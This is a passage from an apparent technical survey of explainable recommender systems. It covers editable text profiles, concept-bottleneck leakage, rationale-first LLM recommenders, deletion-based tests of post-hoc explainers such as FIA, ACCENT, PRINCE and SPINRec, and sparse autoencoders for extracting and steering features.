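Öncel and colleagues used a language model to add or remove a single genre, colour or other tag in each profile, then compared the share of the top 20 items with that attribute before and after. Two other language models judged that at least 98% of the clothing edits had left the rest of the profile intact. With film profiles, additions generally raised the share and removals lowered it for all seven recommenders that they combined with CCBR. These effects were larger than in TEARS. The share of dramas was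 relatively hard to raise or lower, perhaps because half the films in the catalogue carry that label. Edits had almost no effect for rare kinds of clothing, such as slippers.

Language models wrote the edits in both studies, and the edits for CCBR used the same tags that the text encoder had learned to predict. Radlinski and colleagues note that people tend to describe their film tastes informally and without much detail, so edits written by users may work less well.

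Both systems had trouble with negative statements. When the whole profile was a short request such as "Less horror movies", TEARS tended to recommend more horror, because mentioning a genre was enough to promote it. Penaloza and colleagues got the intended effect by subtracting the text embedding from the history embedding instead of adding it. In practice, this would require a separate classifier to identify negative requests first.

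CCBR's standard version was trained only on descriptions of what people liked, and it did not respond consistently when "enjoys horror" was changed to "dislikes horror". Öncel and colleagues trained another version on profiles that also described dislikes, inferred from ratings of two stars or fewer. In that version, the same edit consistently reduced horror's share of recommendations. Their clothing and music data contain only purchases and plays, with no comparable record of dislikes. A service with similar data might let users write "I dislike horror" even though its recommender was not trained to act on that statement.

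### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A text profile is one form of concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts that all information is meant to pass through before the model makes a prediction. Usually, one part of the model, g, converts the input x into a fixed list of concepts, and another, f, predicts the output y from them, so y = f(g(x)). *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tells two species of sparrow apart by six features, including a striped chest. If the model misses the stripes, a user can switch that feature on, and f recalculates the prediction.

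Bogani and colleagues tested whether such controls help people, in two studies with 705 participants. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. Seeing the concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who saw them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. Across both studies, the benefits depended on the task being difficult, the concepts being easy to identify and people using the controls. Many terms in a film profile, such as "refined", are a matter of opinion and may be harder to check than the markings on a bird.

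Another objection to concept bottleneck models is that standard training requires each unit to predict its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). Suppose a film recommender has a "likes horror" unit, where any positive value means yes. Training might give younger horror fans a value of 1.2 and older ones 1.7, and the rest of the model could use the difference to recommend different films. The unit would predict the concept perfectly, but its label would not mention age. Switching the unit off would remove the information about age along with the preference for horror.

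This is called leakage. Almudévar and colleagues measured it by training image classifiers while leaving some relevant properties out of the list of concepts. They then tested how much the models' internal values revealed about the missing properties, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. In one data set, where the task was to identify an object's shape, the concept bottleneck's values removed 28% of the uncertainty about the missing properties, compared with 35% for a model trained without concepts. They also removed 7% of the uncertainty about a property that was irrelevant to the task.

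Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

γ × Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

Here zⱼ is the value of unit j and cⱼ is its concept. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty is zero when the full input gives no more information about the unit's value than the concept alone does. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the unit's average value and a fixed target, which is 3 for yes and −3 for no. In the horror example, training would push both age groups towards 3, removing the difference between them.

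At the strictest setting, the penalty removed all measured leakage from the shape task, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The ordinary bottleneck had been getting most of its accuracy from information that its concepts did not cover. On a set of everyday photographs, the penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

These experiments used only images, but the objection also bears on TEARS. When α is below 1, the history embedding can affect recommendations without going through the text. Suppose, for simplicity, that an item's score is a weighted average of a text score and a history score, with weight α on the text score. A horror film scores 8 on both and a comedy scores 3 on both. The user then deletes every mention of horror, and the horror film's text score falls to 0. At α = 1 the comedy now wins 3 to 0, but at α = 0.5 the horror film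 still wins 4 to 3, and the user can't tell why from the profile.

Leakage is possible even at α = 1, because training pulls the text embedding towards the history embedding. The encoder may therefore learn to use phrases that GPT happens to favour for certain kinds of users. A reader would see those phrases without knowing how they affected the recommendations, although rewording the profile could reveal the effect.

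The penalty needs a fixed list of labelled concepts, which free text does not have. For future work, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate variable for useful information that the concepts leave out, so that each named unit carries only information about its own concept. A recommender could similarly score the history separately and show the user how much it contributed to each recommendation. The user would then know how much the profile had left out, but not what that information was.

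### Reasons written before the recommendation

Companies have begun to build recommenders around large language models, such as ByteDance's HLLM and Kuaishou's OneRec (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*). Such a model can write a reason for a recommendation before it names the item, as OneRec-Think (2025) does. Because the reason comes first, it could affect the choice, but the order alone does not show that it does.

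Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, trained a small model at SK Telecom to write a reason before naming an item to recommend. To create the training data, they gave a larger model each user's history and the item the user chose next, and asked it to explain why the choice made sense. The small model learned to write similar reasons without being given the chosen item.

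This improved accuracy. For office products, the model put the right item first 5.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the best collaborative filter. The same trained model did worse when it had to name the item without writing a reason, so writing the reason helped, but possibly because of the extra computation rather than what the reason said. Park and colleagues do not report testing whether changing the reason changed the item. In an eight-week trial, customers clicked on the model's recommendations 1.61 times as often as on a conventional system's. Only the model's recommendations came with reasons, so the higher click rate could reflect better choices, more persuasive presentation, or both.

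Hou, Wang and Kang (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, tested the written reasons directly. Their system, PROVE-REC, uses a language model in two passes. The first pass produces a "preference proof", which here means a short list of checkable claims that each cite past purchases, not a logical derivation. In their example, a user has praised the comfort of one pair of headphones, complained about the battery life of some earbuds and praised a headset's microphone. The proof states that the user prefers comfort, citing the headphones, and avoids short battery life, citing the earbuds. The second pass predicts the next item from only the claims and the cited purchases.

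One check tests whether a claim depends on its evidence. It hides the cited purchase and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the claim, then does the same with an uncited purchase that had a similar rating and was nearby in the history. The claim passes if hiding the cited purchase lowers the likelihood more. The other check tests whether the claim affects the recommendation. It deletes the claim, keeps the cited purchases, and compares the item the user chose next with its strongest competitor in a sample. The claim passes if deleting it shrinks the chosen item's lead.

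Hou and colleagues also used both checks as training penalties. Without the penalties, the claims passed at close to the rate expected by chance. They did much better when the system had trained on the checks:

| Data | Claim depends on its evidence: without penalties | With penalties | Claim affects the recommendation: without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 51.9% | 76.8% | 53.2% | 82.1% |
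| Tools | 51.1% | 73.9% | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Yelp | 50.9% | 67.4% | 51.8% | 72.6% |

The full system was also more accurate than the version without penalties, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0356 for groceries, compared with 0.0344. A version that wrote free-form reasons scored 0.0328, slightly less than one that used the reviews directly and gave no reasons.

The low pass rates without penalties are more informative than the higher ones because they show that a model can write tidy claims with citations and make almost no use of them. The higher rates come from the same checks the system trained on, so they may overstate how well the claims would do on a different test. The training proofs also contained only 1.0 to 1.2 claims on average, so deleting a claim often left none. The check then compared having some claim with having none, which is weak evidence of whether the particular claim mattered.

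The second check also falls short of the edit test. It measures the lead of the item the user later chose, but a live system cannot know that item in advance and may not recommend it. Deleting a claim does not reveal whether the model follows the claim's meaning, and TEARS showed that a request for less of a genre can produce more of it. A stricter test would change "prefers comfort" to "avoids comfort" before the second pass and check whether comfortable headsets dropped down the list the user would see.

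## The case for explaining a black-box recommender afterwards

Readable sums and editable profiles restrict what the recommender can compute. A service that adds explanations afterwards can use whichever model recommends best, and its engineers can replace the explainer without changing that model. They can also often test whether an explanation is faithful. If it lists three films as the reason for a recommendation, they can delete those films from the user's history and run the recommender again to see whether the recommendation changes.

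The service can test an explanation by feeding the model altered histories, and discard any claim that fails. This answers Rudin's objection that nobody can tell whether an explanation is right in a particular case. Outsiders usually can't run the test. Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues (2019) say in *PRINCE* that only the service can produce true explanations, while third parties can only find links that look convincing.

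### Testing an explanation by deletion

EASE needs no separate explainer, but its toy example makes the test easy to check. User c has watched films 1 and 3, and EASE gives film 2 a score of 0.5. Deleting film 1 from user c's history takes the score to 0, while deleting film 3 leaves it at 0.5. Film 3 is therefore not the reason for the score, but an explainer that could not see the weights might name it, and the explanation would look plausible because user b watched films 2 and 3.

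To turn this into a measurement, let x be the user's history, y the recommended item and f_y(x) the recommender's score for it. Let E be the k past items that the explanation ranks as most important. The deletion and insertion scores are

DEL = f_y(x without E) / f_y(x)

INS = f_y(E alone) / f_y(x)

A faithful explanation should have a low DEL and a high INS. With k = 1, naming film 1 gives user c a DEL of 0 and an INS of 1, while naming film 3 gives a DEL of 1 and an INS of 0. A third measure, POS@5, is 1 if the item stays in the top five recommendations after the deletion and 0 if it drops out, so a low average is better. Researchers also delete the history in steps, starting with the most important items, and average the results to avoid choosing a single k.

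These tests keep the trained model fixed. The answer changes if the service deletes the record and retrains the model. Without user c's viewing of film 1, retraining gives film 3 a weight of 1/11 towards film 2, so user c's score falls to 0.09 instead of 0. Without user c's viewing of film 3, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.45 instead of staying the same. Keeping the model fixed shows what would happen if the user removed a film from their history today. Retraining also accounts for the record's effect on what the model learned about everyone's tastes. Ordinary matrix factorisation needs at least some refitting, because it stores each user's embedding rather than recomputing it from their history.

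### Finding the past actions that mattered

A user with 120 films has 2^120 possible sets of films to delete, so an explainer has to find good candidates without trying them all.

LIME-RS fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box around one recommendation. It feeds the recommender many sampled inputs, records the scores and fits a weighted sum to them, and the weights serve as the explanation. This is the kind of second model that Rudin criticises, although it only has to match the black box near that one recommendation.

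Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The user's films are added to an empty history one at a time, in every possible order, and each film's value is the average amount by which adding it raises the score. This gives credit to films that can substitute for one another, which deleting one film at a time can miss. For example, LIA's OR rule added 0.72 to the score of *The Green Mile* for a user who had watched two of the films it listed, *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Schindler's List*. Deleting either film alone doesn't change the 0.72, so single deletions give neither film any credit for it. Each is added before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.36 for that rule. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of films, so practical versions have to approximate them.

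Influence functions estimate what retraining would do without actually retraining. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, adapted them to recommenders in a method called FIA. If z is one past rating, g the predicted rating and n the number of training ratings, removing z changes the prediction by approximately

Δg ≈ (1/n) × ∇gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

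∇L(z) describes how rating z pushes the model's parameters during training. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, gives an estimate of how far the parameters would shift without z. ∇g then converts that shift into a change in the prediction. In matrix factorisation, a prediction uses only one user's embedding and one item's, so FIA leaves out all other parameters and every rating that involves neither the user nor the item. For the largest model that Cheng and colleagues tested on Yelp data, this cut the time per prediction from 2,242 seconds to 0.93.

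FIA was tested on 100 predictions by removing the rating it ranked as most influential and retraining the model. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in the predictions was 0.98 or more for matrix factorisation and 0.92 to 0.93 for neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which can replace the dot product with a neural network. The test covered only the largest effect in each case because the randomness of retraining would have obscured smaller ones.

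Even the earlier ratings that most influence a prediction can have tiny effects on it. Cheng and colleagues explain a predicted rating of 4.04 for *The Lion King* by listing six of the user's 53 earlier ratings, and they suggest telling the user that the prediction is mostly due to those six. They estimate that removing the most influential of the six would change the prediction by only 0.036. The explanation therefore ranks the ratings correctly but greatly overstates the effect of each one.

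*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, a method that explains a recommendation by looking for a small set of the user's past actions without which another item would have ranked first. Deleting an action that supports both items equally wouldn't change their order, so ACCENT estimates how much each action contributes to the gap in score between the recommended item and a rival. It adds actions to the explanation, starting with the most influential, until their total estimated influence exceeds the gap. It does this for each rival in the original top list and returns the smallest set. In one example, a user who had not watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather* would have received *Apt Pupil* instead of *The Godfather Part II*. Other explanations are harder to guess, such as the one that attributed a recommendation of *The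 Devil's Advocate* to *Speed*, *Eraser* and *It's a Wonderful Life*.

Tran and colleagues tested these explanations by retraining. The predicted replacement took first place in about 82% of cases for the recommender RCF, but in only 57% for NCF. They attribute the failures to FIA leaving out some of the parameters that a deletion affects, and to the adding up of separate influences, which can overestimate their joint effect and make ACCENT stop too early. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also warns that ACCENT's search can produce smaller explanations with more errors. Explanations built from RCF's attention weights did worse than ACCENT's, at 73% to 77%.

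PRINCE avoids such errors by using a simpler kind of recommender. Users, items, reviews and categories form a network, and a random walk starts at the user, follows links and keeps jumping back to the user. The recommender picks the item that the walk reaches most often. Deleting an action removes one of the links leading out of the user. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that adding up a fixed contribution from each remaining action shows whether the recommended item beats a given rival. In their small example, two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022 to the recommended item's lead. The sum is positive, so this item comes first. Deleting the first action leaves −0.022, so the rival wins. Because the contributions do not depend on which other actions have been deleted, deleting the actions with the largest contributions first always finds a smallest possible set that puts the rival ahead.

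On Amazon data, PRINCE had to remove an average of 3.4 of a user's actions to replace the top recommendation with another item from the original top five, and 1.8 when the replacement could come from the top 20. One user saw a baby stroller recommended first because of a single high rating for a storage unit. Without that rating, a Google Chromecast would have come first. PRINCE's guarantee covers only recommenders that rank items by random walks, so a service with a large neural ranker would have to give up its model to use it.

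### Learned explainers and path integration

LXR trains a neural network to explain recommendations. The network takes a user's history and a recommended item and produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each past item (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026, *Why This, Not That?*). Training favours masks that pick out a few items whose removal makes the recommendation disappear. It uses the recommender but keeps its weights frozen. Once trained, LXR produces an explanation in one pass. The explainer is a second black box, but engineers can test its explanations by deleting the items it picks out, without understanding how it works inside.

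Varasteh and colleagues adapt LXR to explain why item A ranks above item B. In the simplest version, they multiply each film's value in A's mask by one minus its value in B's. A film with values of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The second film matters less to A but better explains why A ranks above B.

*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) presents SPINRec, which needs no trained explainer. SPINRec adapts path integration, which is widely used for image and language models, and works in four steps.

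1. Sample real users from the data to serve as baselines. Gains level off at about ten.
2. For each baseline history z, draw a straight line to the user's own history x. A point on the line is r(t) = t·x + (1 − t)·z, where t runs from 0 to 1.
3. Follow the line and add up how sensitive the score is to each item. Item i receives mᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_y(r(t))/∂rᵢ dt. Across all items, these amounts add up to the difference between the two users' scores, f_y(x) − f_y(z).
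4. Measure the fidelity of each baseline's list of amounts and keep the best list.

The usual baseline is an empty watch history. An item the user hasn't watched is then 0 in both the baseline and the user's history, so its attribution is always zero, even though recommenders also learn from what people haven't watched. If the baseline is another real user's history, some of those items have a value of 1 in the baseline and can receive a nonzero attribution.

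Real baselines have a matching weakness, as the toy data show. If the baseline for user c is user e, who has watched only film 3, film 1 receives (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. If the baseline is instead user a, who has watched films 1 and 2, film 1 receives (1 − 1) × 0.5 = 0 because users a and c have both watched it, and the explanation misses the only film that mattered. Step 4 is meant to reject such lists.

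### How SPINRec compares with the other methods

Barkan and colleagues compared SPINRec with other explainers on matrix factorisation (MF), NCF and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses a user's history and predicts items from the result. Their MF computes the user's embedding directly from the history, so they could delete items without retraining. The table gives the stepwise version of POS@5, where lower scores are better, for films (MovieLens 1M) and music (Yahoo! Music).

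| Method | Films, MF | Films, VAE | Films, NCF | Music, MF | Music, VAE | Music, NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 | 0.246 | 0.280 | 0.238 |
| Path integration without sampling | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.256 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.263 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.210 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.253 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 | 0.282 | 0.393 | 0.267 |
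| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 | 0.360 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 | 0.364 | 0.541 | 0.312 |
| SHAP4Rec | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.605 | 0.561 |

SPINRec came first in every column, and was also first or joint first on the stepwise deletion and insertion scores. DeepSHAP and SHAP4Rec both approximate Shapley values, yet one did fairly well and the other came last throughout, so the choice of approximation can matter more than the theory behind it. Results for a third data set, from Pinterest, are in the project's code repository.

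This comparison favours SPINRec in one respect, because step 4 selects an explanation by a fidelity metric and the experiment then judges the explanation by fidelity metrics. Barkan and colleagues do not name the metric they use for selection. When they discuss how much computation it requires, they describe a counterfactual evaluation that repeatedly alters the history, which is also how POS, DEL and INS work. The selection metric may be one of these reported measures, and it is at least closely related to them.

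Selecting explanations by testing them is legitimate. The test needs only the recommender, the user's history and the recommended item, all of which a live service has. If deleting part of the history removes the item from the list during selection, it will also remove it from the user's list. But Barkan and colleagues gave SPINRec about ten candidates to choose from, while most of the other methods had one. Path integration without sampling did about as well as FIA, and slightly worse on the VAE, so most of SPINRec's lead over FIA there comes from sampling and selection, whose effects the experiment does not separate. A fairer test would also run the other methods several times with different settings and keep the best result from each.

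Other groups' rankings differ. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, re-implemented eleven explainers, not including SPINRec. For MF on film data, LIME-RS came a close second to LXR when they deleted the most important items first, and beat it when they deleted the least important first. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, used a VAE and the same film data as Barkan and colleagues. They counted how many films each method had to delete to push the top recommendation out of the top five. SPINRec succeeded for every user, with 12.3 deletions on average. ACCENT, which Barkan and colleagues had ranked near the bottom, succeeded for 99% with 10.4 deletions. Simply deleting the films most similar to the recommended one worked for 96% of users, compared with 93% for LXR and 84% for LIME-RS. SPINRec did well in both studies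 that included it, but the order of the other methods depends heavily on who runs them and how.

### Short explanations often fail the deletion test

A service has room to name perhaps three or four films in an explanation, and Barkan and colleagues tested lists of that length. After they deleted the four films that SPINRec ranked highest, the recommended film was still in the top five for 91% of users with MF, 69% with the VAE and 64% with NCF. The figures for music were between 45% and 50%. In the worst case, films with MF, the deletion lowered the recommended film's score by only 6% on average. "Because you watched these four films" would be a poor account of most such recommendations, even though SPINRec was the best explainer in the comparison.

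The same four films do much better on the insertion test. With MF, they alone gave the recommended film 88% of its full score. But the four films chosen by SHAP4Rec, the weakest explainer, gave it 68%, so a high insertion score is easy to get from this model. With the VAE, SPINRec's four films gave the recommended film 4.5 times its original score. Because an insertion score can exceed 100%, it can't be read as the share of a recommendation that the explanation accounts for. Many films in a long history support the same recommendation, so any few of them may be enough to produce it even though none is necessary.

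Explanations that list more items pass the deletion test more often. Nguyen and colleagues let ACCENT and LXR each set the number of films to delete. With MF, ACCENT deleted about one film and pushed the recommendation out of the top three in 18% of cases, while LXR deleted eleven and succeeded in 81%. Some explainers for recommenders that compute over the whole network of users and items deleted tens of thousands of interactions, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

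Cahlik and colleagues tried to shorten the lists by having a language model summarise them. The model received the genres and release years of up to 20 films from the deletion list and 20 from the rest of the user's history, and wrote a line about what set the first group apart. In the combination that distinguished the two groups best, the line matched 50% of the deleted films and 28% of the others. One line, about comedies from the 1980s and 1990s, matched only 25% of the deleted films it was meant to describe and 45% of the rest. A service could therefore start with a set of films that passes the deletion test and still show its users a sentence that is close to a justification.

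### Random samples and unrealistic histories

Methods that sample at random can give different explanations of the same recommendation. In *An analysis of local explanation with LIME-RS*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022) ran LIME-RS ten times for each user's top recommended film, changing only the random seed. Each explanation ranked genres by importance. For one recommender on MovieLens 1M, the genre most often ranked first held that place in 91% of runs on average, but the genre most often ranked fifth held that place in only 57%.

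Anelli and colleagues also checked whether the recommended film belonged to the genre that LIME-RS ranked first. For a second recommender on the same data, the film did not belong to that genre in 54% of the explanations, even though LIME-RS ranked the same genre first in 89% of runs. A service could fix the random seed, which would make each explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Drawing more samples should reduce the variation but would take more computation. Influence functions, PRINCE and a trained LXR do not draw new samples for each explanation. SPINRec does, so two runs could list different films, although its last step favours lists that pass a test.

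A harder objection to the test is that deleting the most important films one after another can leave a history unlike any real user's, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real users. SPINRec's baselines are real users, but its lines also pass through artificial histories in which a user has "half watched" a film.

Small deletions are easier to defend in recommendation than in image recognition, where blanking out part of a photograph produces an image that no camera would record. Everyone's history was once shorter, and many services let people remove items from it. If someone can delete two films, the model's response is what they will actually get, however unusual the remaining history is. This defence is much weaker for the stepwise scores in the table, which also average over histories with most of their films removed.

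Retraining on the reduced data avoids testing a trained model on unfamiliar input, but doing it for every user and item would take too much computation. Salmeron and Arévalo reduce the computation by grouping users and items into blocks, deleting a whole block of interactions and then retraining. In their tests on film and Amazon data, recommendations at the top of the list often depended more on particular blocks than those lower down did, and deleting some blocks improved the recommendations. An engineer could use this method to find harmful training data. It does not show individual users which of their own actions mattered, and the results depend on how users and items are grouped.

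### Systems that learn to write reviews

Other systems explain recommendations in fluent sentences instead of lists of films. Many of them learn from users' reviews, assuming that a review of a hotel contains the reasons for recommending it. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object that a review records someone's opinion of an item, not the recommender's reasons for choosing it. Their examples of generated explanations include "the pool is nice" for a hotel and, for a restaurant, a statement written as if by a diner that "we" ordered the drunken noodles and pad thai.

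The usual scores don't reveal the problem because they compare the generated text with a real review. Sani and colleagues show that BLEU, which counts shared phrases, gives zero to a sentence that makes the same point as the review in different words. BERTScore, which compares meanings word by word, gives 0.94 to "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I". Neither score can measure fidelity because neither involves running the recommender, so a system could score perfectly on both even if its recommender chose items at random.

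In their own system, FIRE, a language model extracts users' needs (such as a wish to exercise) and items' features (such as a well-equipped gym) from the reviews. A separate model made of decision trees uses these to predict whether the user will like the item. Shapley values identify the needs and features that most affected the prediction, and a language model turns them into a sentence. The sentence is therefore based on what the predictor used, though the language model could still distort that information, as happened with the summaries of deleted films.

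FIRE also lacks the main advantage of explaining a recommender afterwards, which is that a company can keep its existing black box. FIRE replaces the recommender with one whose inputs people can name. Applying the same method to an ordinary recommender would produce Shapley values for individual past items or for the unnamed dimensions of an embedding, and the language model's account of what those items or dimensions had in common would be a guess.

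## The case for extracting readable features from a trained model

The dimensions of an embedding have no names, which is why FIRE had to replace the recommender with one whose inputs people could name. But the information in an embedding may still break down into nameable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network used to find these parts by rewriting an embedding as a few active features from a larger set. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, such as "horror film". The recommender can stay as it is. Researchers developed the technique mainly to interpret language models, and several groups have since applied it to recommenders.

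### From an embedding to a list of features

An encoder turns the embedding e into a list of activations z, and a decoder turns the activations back into an approximate embedding ẽ:

z = ReLU(W_enc e + b)

ẽ = W_dec z + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the embedding space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers in both parts to minimise

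‖e − ẽ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most activations to zero. Another version, TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so designers can choose the number of active features directly.

The sparsity penalty makes training favour some directions over others, which ordinary matrix factorisation does not do. In the earlier example, a rotation turned the tastes "funny" and "informative" into two dimensions with no clear meaning. Someone who likes only funny videos, with a strength of 3, has the rotated embedding (2.12, 2.12). Describing this user takes a total activation of 4.24 along the rotated axes but only 3 with a feature that points in the "funny" direction, so the penalty favours that feature. For the user who liked both kinds of video, whose rotated embedding is (0.71, 2.12), the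 penalty favours the rotated axes, because the total activation is 2.83 along them and 3 with the two named features. The method therefore works best when most users or items have only a few of the possible tastes or properties.

Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than the embedding has dimensions, because a short list of numbers can represent many concepts if only a few are present at a time. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong et al., 2026) explains why user embeddings might have this structure. Suppose that each of a user's purchases comes from one of a few "modes", such as dog lover or new parent, and that the user's embedding is the average of the purchases' embeddings. The user's embedding will then equal, on average, the sum of the modes' typical embeddings, each weighted by its share of the user's purchases.

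Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon tested whether an autoencoder can recover known modes. They defined 75 modes, gave each of 100,000 artificial users between two and six, and had a language model write the purchase histories. They then trained a recommender on these histories and an autoencoder with 300 features on its user embeddings. The autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 modes. K-means, an older method that sorts users into clusters and measures each user's closeness to each cluster's centre, found 52% of the modes. But the artificial users were designed to fit the theory, and real users may not fit it.

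Real data come with no list of correct features, so researchers have to name the features they extract. They usually collect the items that activate a feature most and ask a language model what these items have in common, or they check which existing tags the items share.

### Keeping the recommender's scores

A recommender compares two embeddings, so a small error in one of them may or may not change which item ranks first. In an invented example, a user has the embedding (3, 0.5), film A has (1, 2) and film B has (1, 1). The dot products are 4 for A and 3.5 for B. If the autoencoder reconstructs the user as (2, 0.5), the squared error is 1 and A still ranks first, by 3 to 2.5. If it reconstructs the user as (3, −0.5), the squared error is again 1, but B ranks first, by 2.5 to 2.

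Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore add a term that compares scores. They pass the reconstructed embeddings through the recommender, whose own weights stay frozen, and train the autoencoder to minimise

α‖e − ẽ‖² + β × (1/|S|) × Σ (ŷᵤᵢ − ỹᵤᵢ)² + sparsity penalties

S is a random sample of user–item pairs, ŷᵤᵢ is the recommender's original score for user u and item i, and ỹᵤᵢ is the score it gives when using the reconstructed embeddings. In the invented example, the new term is 1 for the harmless reconstruction and 2.5 for the one that reverses the order.

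When Arviv and colleagues set β to zero, the reconstructed top-30 lists matched the originals poorly. Raising β improved the match up to a point but also made the activations less sparse. The features were most coherent at intermediate values of β.

The experiments used matrix factorisation (MF) and neural collaborative filtering (NCF) on film and music data. For films, the autoencoder had 22 features for an embedding of 20 numbers. GPT-4.5 named each feature from the items that activated it most, and Arviv and colleagues then checked the names against genre labels in the data. The table gives the share of the top 10 and top 50 films whose genre label matched the feature's name.

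| Feature | MF, top 10 | MF, top 50 | NCF, top 10 | NCF, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Comedy | 100% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Science fiction | 100% | 100% | 70% | 64% |
| Children's | 90% | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| Drama | 100% | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| Crime | 80% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Animation | 40% | 48% | 100% | 76% |
| Action | 90% | 60% | none found | none found |

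Some labels fit much better than others. Under MF, fewer than half the films that ranked highest on the "animation" feature were animated. The 65% for drama under NCF is less impressive than it looks, because dramas are so common. They make up 47% of viewings in a larger film dataset used in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025).

Arviv and colleagues also found a feature for popularity in every model. The ten films that activated it most ranked, on average, in the top 4.4% by popularity under matrix factorization and the top 1% under neural collaborative filtering. The autoencoder was given no information about popularity, so the feature came from the recommender's embeddings.

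These figures cover only the items at the top of each feature's list. A feature whose top items all belong to one genre could still miss most of that genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that their best horror feature was active on 89% of viewings of horror films, but their best drama feature was active on only 37% of viewings of dramas.

### Features and ordinary neurons

Klenitskiy and colleagues studied sequential recommenders, which predict the next item from a user's history, taken in order. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the 64 numbers that one block of the recommender outputs. For each genre, they found the feature and the original number that correlated with it best. On film data, these correlations averaged 0.44 for the features and 0.20 for the original numbers. The averages were 0.29 and 0.14 for a second recommender, and 0.32 and 0.16 on music data.

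The best of 2,048 candidates should beat the best of 64 partly by chance, although using more than 256 features made little difference. The features did worse for very broad categories. For example, one of the original numbers tracked pop music better than any feature did, because the features had split pop into smaller groups. The autoencoder also found categories that were not on the list of genres, including Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series and non-English-language films.

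Klenitskiy and colleagues compared their features with the output of a whole block, not with the hidden neurons inside it. A function such as ReLU acts on each hidden neuron separately, so individual neurons have a significance that the axes of an embedding lack. Comparing the features with these neurons would show whether the autoencoder reveals anything that the recommender's own neurons don't. This comparison isn't possible for matrix factorisation, which has no hidden neurons.

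### Turning features up and down

Steering means changing recommendations by raising or lowering a feature. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users and editors steer with a panel of labelled features. It places the autoencoder inside the recommender, between the part that turns a user's history into an embedding and the part that turns the embedding into scores. The scores then depend on the reconstructed embedding, so reconstruction errors make the recommendations worse.

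To measure the loss, Spišák and colleagues trained 288 sparse autoencoders on film and music data, using three sizes each of ELSA, the linear model with embeddings, and MultVAE, a variational autoencoder. On film data, a version of ELSA with 1,024 dimensions kept 87% of its NDCG@20 with eight active features per user. With 32 active features, it kept 94% of its NDCG@20 and 95% of its Recall@20, which measures how many of the user's hidden choices appear in the top 20. Training the autoencoder to match only the embedding's direction, not its length, raised both figures to 97%, but the same change badly damaged MultVAE's recommendations.

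Steering takes one line of arithmetic. The system scales the user's activations so that they add up to 1, which gives z̄, and then moves a share α of the total to the chosen feature j:

z_new = (1 − α) × z̄ + α × (1 for feature j, 0 for all others)

The model originally recommended mostly classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir to a user who had watched 33 films. With α set to 0.15, raising the "Children" feature added *Toy Story*. Raising "Love story" added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing tastes.

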